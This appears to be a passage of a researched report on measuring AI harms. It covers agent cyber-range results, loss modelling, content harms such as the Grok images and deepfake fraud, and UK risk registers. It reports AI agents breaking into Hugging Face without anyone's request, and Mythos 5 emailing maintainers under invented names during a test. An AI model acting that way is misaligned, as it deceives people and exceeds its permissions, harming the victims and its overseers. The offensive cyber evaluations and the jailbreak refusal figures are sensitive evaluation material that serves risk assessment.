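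The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can scan every machine at full speed, which a firm's security staff would probably notice. The test also skips the initial break-in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell from the result whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

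### A harder range, solved in every completed run

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

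On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents had no login credentials and were told only to gain administrator control of the research systems. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use.

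Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but nobody was there to respond to an alarm. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Unlike most companies' networks, this one had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, which could make it either harder or easier to attack.

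Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. But every run used the same network with the same faulty router, so the results don't show what share of real networks it could break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own, but he gave no percentage. He also said, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

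AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. But success rates against real companies could be lower, because defenders can cut an attack short. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found almost no progress in evasion, the skill that would matter most against such defenders. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%.

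### How quickly the scores are rising

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It uses a set of short security exercises and defines each one's length as the time experts took to do it, or estimated it would take. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked the start of a faster trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers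 find*.

The latest points on AISI's curve are the least certain, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and few people have been timed doing them. To keep models comparable over time, AISI limits how much text each model can process. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Doubling the length of tasks a model can complete doesn't translate into double the damage, because the effect depends on how many more organisations the model can now break into. Suppose the easiest way into one firm takes an expert one hour and the easiest way into another takes three. A model that advances from two-hour to four-hour tasks becomes much more dangerous to the second firm but no more dangerous to the first, which it could already break into. Nobody has measured how many organisations each doubling would newly expose.

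The number of people who can use these skills depends partly on open-weight models. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and about as well on cyber ranges as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

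Haigh expects open-weight models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's coming release in September 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, such models would arrive between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that its figure for the lag can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that closed models made after February.

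Price matters as well as skill. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### A formula for expected loss

Risk analysts combine the number of attacks, their success rate and their cost in a simple formula:

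expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The table uses invented figures for a group of firms before and after attackers get cheap agents.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people attack by hand | 1,000 | 10% | £200,000 | £20 million |
| Agents attack more firms, less skilfully | 10,000 | 5% | £200,000 | £100 million |
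| Agents attack, and a new defence halves their success | 10,000 | 2.5% | £200,000 | £50 million |

The agents are half as likely to succeed as the people they replace, yet the expected loss is five times as high. The new defence saves £50 million a year but still leaves losses at two and a half times the original £20 million. To return to that level, the firms would have to cut the agents' success rate to 1%. The same defence would have saved only £10 million a year against the original attackers, so a measure that was once too expensive may now be worth buying.

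Attempts rise because attackers can profit even when most attempts fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers a criminal who wants the highest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones. Such an attacker breaks even when the chance of success equals the cost of an attempt divided by the revenue from a success. If an attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and a success brings in $20,000, the break-even rate is 0.84%. If the attempt instead takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the break-even rate is 25%.

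In this example, a defence that halves the success rate from 5% to 2.5% cuts the attacker's average profit from $832 to $332 per attempt, so the attacker still has good reason to continue. A defence that pushes the rate below 0.84% would make attacks unprofitable, and the number of attempts should then fall too. Real attackers have other costs, such as servers and money laundering, so the true threshold is higher.

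A cyber range measures only part of one term, the chance of success. Suppose an agent finishes a range 60% of the time. If it gains a foothold in a real firm in 10% of cases, and defenders fail to stop it in half of those, its overall chance of success is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 3%. That is much lower than the test score, though not far from the 4.5% of targets that the Vapor Panda group is known to have breached. The range does not measure the number of attempts or the loss per success.

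### How published models fill in the terms

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate all the terms for several kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts by selecting scenarios and splitting each attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The modellers then use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate a baseline, which is the risk with little or no use of AI.

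Next they choose measurable indicators of how much AI helps an attacker, and estimate the "uplift", meaning how each one changes the baseline. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift in a Delphi study, in which experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. SaferAI also experimented with language models as estimators, because experts' time is scarce. One expert reviewed all of those estimates and picked out implausible ones.

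An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), addresses the hardest step, converting a test score into a probability. Its scenario has six parts, from the number of criminals and their attempts to the economic damage, and the paper estimates the chance of success for only one of them.

SaferAI's final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input, multiplies these values to get one possible yearly loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a range of losses with a probability for each part of it. For example, suppose experts replace the single figures in the table with ranges: 5,000 to 20,000 attempts, a success rate of 2% to 10%, and a loss of £50,000 to £500,000. Assume each range has a 90% probability of containing the true value and each input follows a lognormal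 distribution, in which high values trail off slowly.

The middle estimate is then about £71 million a year, and 90% of the simulated losses fall between roughly £15 million and £340 million. The average is about £111 million because a few very bad outcomes raise it. Multiplying the three lowest values gives £5 million, and multiplying the three highest gives £1 billion, but the three inputs are rarely all extreme at once. The simulation assumes the inputs vary independently. If attackers who make more attempts also cause larger losses, very high totals become more likely.

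Estimating expected damage relies on expert judgement at almost every stage. Testers can measure a model's score, and investigators can count some past attacks, but nobody has measured how much a higher score raises the chance of a real break-in. Even the current rate of attacks is uncertain. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In the same period, its warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. The two figures measure different things, and neither includes attempts that failed unnoticed.

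Experts can also make the same mistake. AISI's staff know as much about these tests as anyone, and they wrongly expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. A simulation can't correct this kind of error because it only calculates what the experts' estimates imply. The models are more useful for comparing choices than for predicting total losses. If the success rate is wrong by a factor of three, the estimated loss is too, but a defence that halves the success rate still halves the loss.

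### When many organisations fail together

An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a break-in that costs £1 million. The expected yearly loss is £10 million. If the break-ins are independent, the number of firms hit in a year will be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time, and insurers and repair companies can plan for that range.

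Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same remote-access software, and the 1% is the chance that attackers find a flaw in it and break into every firm. The expected loss is still £10 million a year, but that average hides the fact that all the losses now fall, on average, in one year out of 100, when they total £1 billion. In that year the cost per firm would probably rise as well, because the firms would all need the same investigators and replacement equipment at once.

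If half the firms switched to a different product with a separate 1% risk, the average loss would again stay the same. Bad years would come about twice as often, but nearly all of them would cost £500 million instead of £1 billion. A government that has to keep hospitals and power stations running may well prefer this.

The autumn break-in at ConnectWise, which reached at least 162 customers through one supplier, shows that such links exist. Agents could also cause simultaneous failures at firms that share no software, because an attacker can run many copies at once. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* considers future agents that could independently run campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months. An attacker could use one against a whole sector, such as energy or finance, and it would attack the targets in parallel. A model that multiplies the average number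 of attempts by the average success rate would leave out this danger unless it included a scenario in which many attempts succeed together.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The optimistic case depends on defenders finding flaws before attackers do. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. An earlier model had found 22 in version 148. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The counts don't show how serious the flaws were, and the searches covered different versions, but a twelvefold difference is hard to attribute to the change of version alone.

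Two UK government pilots have used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI spent two weeks trying the same on a copy of its own research platform and found a wrong setting that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own code and settings before anyone attacks, and one repair by a software maker protects every customer who installs it. Developers can also give defenders a new model before the public gets it.

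Those who think attackers benefit more point out that after somebody finds a flaw, the software maker has to write and test an update, and each customer has to install it. The essay in Just Security argues that finding and exploiting flaws has always been quicker than repairing them, and that agents could widen the gap. Many regional utilities, healthcare providers and volunteer programmers already struggle to follow current security advice. AI can also add to their work. The project behind the free tool cURL stopped offering rewards for bug reports after people flooded it with poor ones written by AI. Old industrial equipment is even harder to protect, since some of it can't run modern security software or take updates.

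Whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it matters more than who finds it. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to turn a new update into an exploit, and agents now need one day. A firm that installs updates after 14 days used to be protected six days before an exploit was ready, but is now exposed for 13 days. A browser that updates itself within hours is as safe as before. A factory controller that nobody can update was always vulnerable, but attackers may not have bothered with it when an exploit took weeks of skilled work.

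So AI probably helps defenders when one maintainer can repair the software for everyone, and helps attackers when systems are old or neglected. In April 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that tools such as Mythos Preview could be a net benefit to security if developers kept them under control. By November he was warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he blamed on long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The benefit to defenders depends on having money and staff for repairs, which better models don't provide.

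Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own attacking agents, confined to audited cyber ranges, to learn which weaknesses criminals will exploit. This could help an organisation with a long list of flaws decide what to fix first. It would be less useful to one that already knows its equipment is vulnerable and can't afford to replace it.

### Acting on a threshold without a loss estimate

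OpenAI decides what safeguards a model needs without first estimating the damage. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one has to have matching protections. In February 2026 the company treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. The next level is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

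- The model can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also started with an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control of the system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

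Neither condition includes the number of likely attackers, their targets or the cost of an attack. The main advantage of such a threshold is that OpenAI could act before anyone had data on those things, but it is less useful for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn the remaining 8.5% into an expected loss, OpenAI would need to know how many people would try, how often they would try again and what they could do with the answers. It judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but published no figure that a government could compare with the cost of other harms.

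Applying a threshold also requires judgement about what its terms mean. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating. Both assessments can be right, because the threshold's conditions don't specify how well protected a "hardened" target has to be.

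## Harms from what AI systems generate

Harm from AI-generated content has a longer record than attacks by AI agents. That record includes complaints to the police, children's reports of images of themselves, charities' counts of illegal files, and researchers' experiments. These sources measure different things, so their figures can't be added together. The content also harms different people in different ways.

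| Kind of content | Who is hurt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Children whose photos or past abuse offenders reuse | Humiliation, blackmail, renewed abuse of earlier victims |
| Sexual images of real adults without consent | Mostly women, famous or not | Humiliation and harassment in front of people who know them |
| Impersonation for fraud | People and firms that trust a false voice, face or message | Loss of money, sometimes life savings |
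| Disinformation and persuasion | Voters and the public, seldom one identifiable person | Decisions based on false or one-sided claims |
| Biased output | Applicants, claimants and others whom a model rates | Worse treatment, often without knowing it |
| Conversations that encourage self-harm | Users in distress and their families | A model that agrees with or adds to a dangerous plan |

### Sexual images of children

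The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of this abuse for 2025, 14% more than the year before. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), analysts found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most serious legal category.

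Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 still images for 2025 and about 7,000 for 2024, with the 2024 total calculated from the 14% growth. If the charity counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third. But The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts confirmed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

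Counting reports instead of files gives a very different growth rate for the same year. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number of reports containing such material at 491 in 2025, up from 193. One report can cover a single picture or a large collection, so reports can more than double while the number of files barely grows. AI material is still a small part of the charity's work. It handled over 300,000 reports of child sexual abuse material that year, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026), so analysts identified AI material in fewer than one in 600 reports, though they may have mistaken some realistic AI images for photographs.

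Neither figure is a count of children. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its numbers may include many images of the same child, since some creators make large sets. Other images may show no real child but are still illegal in the UK, and the police may have to spend time establishing whether there is a child to rescue.

Report Remove, a service that lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked, is a better guide to the number of children affected. In the first six months of 2026 it received 420 reports from children who believed somebody had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports of confirmed abuse material that involved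 suspected fakes, according to ESCB (2026), a UK child-safeguarding board. These numbers are small compared with the image counts, but each report comes from a child. They also leave out children who are too ashamed to ask for help or don't know the image exists.

### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can post pictures on the social network X when users ask for them. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how, from late December 2025, users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, where the subjects' friends, colleagues or followers could see them. The women included actresses, musicians, influencers and women with no public profile.

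The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images. The same method gave an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children.

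Sampling error would move the larger figure by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Judging what counts as sexualised, or who looks under 18, probably adds more uncertainty than sampling does.

Other analysts used different criteria or time periods. Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days, counting only images of women. According to *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a reprint of their New York Times article, one AI model picked out the women in 525,000 images, another classified the images as sexual or not, and staff checked a selection. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a broader test, minimal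 clothing, and found that 53% of more than 20,000 images met it. In December, the software firm Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, whereas CCDH's total works out to 190 sexualised images a minute. Much of that gap may be due to timing, since requests surged at the end of the month, and some to Copyleaks' narrower definition.

An image alone doesn't show whether its subject is a real person or whether she agreed. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which goes further than CCDH's count. The entry also treats the whole episode as one incident, so an analyst comparing incident counts would give it the same weight as one faked video. The number of women affected is unknown, because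 one woman may appear in hundreds of images.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, after the public protested and regulators began to act, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress people. Nobody could restrict an open-weight image generator in this way if it were running on an offender's own computer.

### Impersonation and fraud

The best official loss figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints that victims file online. The bureau marked 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported internet crime losses that year. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Criminals advertise a fake investment with a generated video of a celebrity or company head, then use a language model to keep up thousands of conversations with people who respond.

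Businesses filed only 135 AI-related complaints about fraudulent payment requests, but lost an average of about $224,000 each. The request might be an email in the chief executive's style or a phone call in a cloned voice. Criminals also clone people's voices to ask their relatives for money in a fake emergency, and victims of these "distress" scams reported losing over $5 million. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each.

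The $893 million probably understates losses from fraud in which AI played some part. A victim who never suspected that a video was fake won't mention AI, and the FBI thinks this is common, since people lost over $8 billion to investment scams of all kinds. But the figure may overstate the damage AI caused, because the FBI counts the whole loss whenever AI appears in a complaint, and some of these scams would have worked with a script written by a person. The FBI began marking complaints as AI-related only in 2025, so there is no earlier year for comparison.

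### Persuasion and elections

Disinformation seldom has a victim who can file a complaint, so researchers measure its possible effects in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities, reports the largest recent set, four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

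In the first two experiments, the AI models moved people's ratings by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The gap narrowed after they had eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them, but the model was still more persuasive.

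The models' persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. A campaign that made false claims would therefore lose little persuasive power.

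In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on political attitudes lasted longer, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after 5 to 10 months.

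Whether AI can decide an election is a separate question. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, which is the best kind of evidence for an effect. They also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising that found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. These findings are compatible because a voter may see an advert for half a minute, whereas participants in the AISI and Oxford experiments typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and the researchers paid them for it.

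A candidate who trails by 10,000 votes out of a million has to persuade about 5,000 of the rival's voters to switch. On the generous assumption that each point on the attitude scale switches one person in 100, the immediate effect of 12.9 points means the campaign would need about 39,000 conversations just before polling day. With the effect that remained after several months, it would need about 263,000, or more than a quarter of the electorate. An AI system could hold that many conversations cheaply, but getting voters to take part would be much harder, and the rival could use AI too. The experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people who are willing to talk to it, but weak evidence that it has changed or soon will change a national result. Very close or local contests are more vulnerable because fewer votes would need to switch.

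### Biased output and conversations about self-harm

Biased output is hard to count because its victims usually can't tell that it affected them. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist applicants from two equally qualified groups of 1,000 people each, and it picks 120 from one group and 100 from the other. An audit can show that about 20 people lost an interview, but not which 20. Those people have no reason to suspect bias, since most applicants in both groups got the same rejection letter. An audit also covers only the system and the groups that somebody thought to check.

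In cases of self-harm, the victim is usually known but the cause is disputed. A language model that tends to agree with its users may reinforce a user's hopelessness, and over a long conversation it may help turn a passing thought into a plan. The conversation is private, so no hotline or outside observer sees it, and a person who confides in a chatbot may already have been at high risk. The number of users who mention suicide to a chatbot measures distress among its users, but not how many of them it harmed or persuaded to seek help.

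### How the evidence compares with that for agents

| | Content-related harm | Agents on computer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Over 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025; 420 reports from UK children in half a year | At least 162 ConnectWise customers; about 67,000 people whose data leaked from South Korean banks |
| Severity so far | Lost savings, sexual humiliation, abuse of children | Stolen data and credentials, repair costs, large bills for model use |
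| Reversibility | Low for images and for money sent in cryptocurrency | High for systems with backups, low for stolen data |
| Trend | Rising in the IWF's counts; no earlier year for fraud | Rising since the summer of 2026, along with test scores |
| Main uncertainty | How many cases go unseen, and how much AI added | How many attacks used agents, and how bad the worst one could be |

Only the FBI's figures cover both kinds of harm in the same year, using the same complaint form. The bureau classes ransomware, data breaches, malware, SIM swaps and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as cyber threats. Together they account for 144 AI-related complaints and about $6 million in losses, less than 1% of the AI-related total. On this evidence, AI did far more damage in 2025 through deception than through cyberattacks.

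The gap is smaller than it looks. A victim can recognise a fake video afterwards, but a firm with encrypted files can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote the exploit. The FBI's ransomware loss figures normally exclude lost business and repairs, and they leave out attacks that some firms report to field offices instead. The year also matters, because ARTEX appeared only in July 2026.

The known victims are hard to compare because their harms differ so much. A bank customer whose record an intruder copied may never notice any consequence, but a pensioner who sent $112,000 to a fake investment firm will. The South Korean bank thefts affected more people than all the AI-related fraud complaints, but the fraud almost certainly caused serious harm to more individuals. Content-related harm also falls mostly on people who can't buy their own defences, such as children.

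The order may change again if harms are compared by their worst cases. A fraud or a fake image usually hurts one person or firm at a time, even when there are 3 million images. An attack on a shared supplier can stop many hospitals or utilities at once. No agent attack on record has done that, so the case for ranking agents higher on severity depends on forecasts, while the case for content rests mostly on harm that has already happened. Generated content could also harm many people at once by causing a disputed election, but that too is a forecast.

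Neither group of harms is clearly easier to recover from. About three-quarters of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency, which victims can rarely get back. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Removing a post also doesn't delete saved copies. After an intrusion, a firm can rebuild a server from a backup and replace a stolen password within days. But if the intruder took people's private records, those people are in much the same position as the women in the Grok images, because nobody can recall the copies.

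The IWF's counts can grow because its analysts search more, and Wiz's count of agent attacks probably grew partly because people got better at recognizing them. But the rise in AI videos from 13 to 3,440 is probably too large for better searching to explain.

### Cases that belong to both groups

Some criminals use generated content to break into networks. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements don't quite match the voice, or a cough is audible but not visible. The applicant is probably using a faked voice, and the aim generally appears to be access to the employer's private network. An intruder who gets the job needs no exploit, because the firm issues a login with the privileges that go with the post, and its monitoring software records the intruder's activity as a new employee's work.

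Victims reported almost $13 million in losses from AI-related employment scams in 2025, across 691 complaints. Not all of these complaints concern interviews, and the FBI notes that the interview cases don't seem to involve large dollar losses. Small reported losses would be expected if the intruder wants access, because the damage comes later and the firm may then report it as a data breach without mentioning the interview.

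A deepfake can also defeat an identity check. Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange lets customers who have lost their password prove who they are by holding up their passport and turning their head on camera. A thief with a stolen passport scan could feed generated video of the owner's face into the check, get a new password and transfer the owner's money. The exchange's software would have worked as designed, so the remedy is a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the camera shows, such as a physical security key or a waiting period before large withdrawals. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but it doesn't say how many involved AI.

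An intrusion can also supply the material for harmful content. Criminals can turn private photos from a hacked account into sexual images for blackmail, and a scammer can use a bank's customer records to learn which bank to impersonate and which recent payment to mention. Extortion was the second most common type of AI-related complaint to the FBI, with 1,764 cases, though the bureau doesn't record where the criminals got their material.

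An agent can also write deceptive content as one step in an attack, as Mythos 5 did when it emailed software maintainers under invented names during AISI's test. A filter that checks only for exploits would miss those emails, and one that checks only for harmful text would probably miss them too, because they would seem polite and ordinary.

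## How governments score AI risks

Many governments keep a national risk register, which lists possible emergencies and scores each one for likelihood and severity. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from pandemics to attacks on water companies, so that hospitals, councils and firms know what to prepare for.

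The register scores very different events on the same scales, so it is also the closest thing the UK has to an official comparison between attacks by AI agents and content-related harms. The comparison is very incomplete, because the register has no separate entry for AI agents and does not score most content-related harms.

### From a scenario to a square on the matrix

Officials first choose a reasonable worst case for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In the reasonable worst case for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, an intruder gets into the computers that control a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware, and the company can no longer monitor or control its own systems.

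They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next two years for malicious acts, or five years for everything else, because malicious threats change faster. They assess impact across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the results.

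| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The two scores place the risk on a 25-square grid called the risk matrix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the water attack has a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Attacks on data centres and on police systems have the same scores.

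These scores depend heavily on the scenario. The register has another entry for the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water, and the government raised that entry's impact rating to catastrophic in the same edition. The guide lists deliberate cyberattack as one possible cause of an interrupted supply. The "moderate" rating therefore applies to one particular attack, and a worse one could have an impact closer to catastrophic.

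The words that go with the numbers can also mislead. Infosecurity Magazine gives "highly unlikely" as the label for the 5% to 25% band. According to ITPro, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that the country would suffer a major attack like a recent healthcare breach in Australia. He was talking about a different kind of attack, so both statements can be true, but a hospital manager who heard only the words would get opposite impressions of how urgent the problem is.

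### Where AI appears in the register

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as a long-term risk that could increase harmful misinformation or reduce economic competitiveness. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Jones later became a minister and presented the 2026 edition to Parliament.

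That edition added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the new cyberattack entries to rapid progress in AI, and the guide says AI can automate attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. But neither document lists an AI agent acting alone, or a loss of control over AI, among the new risks. In February, an MP had asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all the risks under review and that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers loss of control in a separate AI risk register.

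Leaving agents out of the register makes some sense. The register mostly sorts cyberattacks by target, and a water company needs much the same emergency plan whether a criminal gang or an agent has disabled its pumps. Sorting by target works reasonably well for directed misuse and hijacked agents, since a person still intends the harm.

Unsanctioned actions are harder to classify. No person asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July, so it's unclear whether officials should treat a similar event as malicious, assessed over two years, or as an accident, assessed over five. The nearest accidental entry is "digital resilience failure", which the government based on the global IT outage of July 2024, when systems stopped working. An agent that keeps working, collects passwords and moves to another company's servers requires a different response, starting with finding out who is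 running it.

The matrix covers disinformation under another new risk, interference in democratic processes. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the register's description, which includes attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening "online information space", harassment of candidates or voters, and the theft and leaking of sensitive information. This entry combines content-related harm with network intrusion, so readers can't tell from its score how much of the danger comes from each. The guide's list of the most significant risks does not mention sexual images, fraud or biased decisions.

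### What moves to the list of chronic risks

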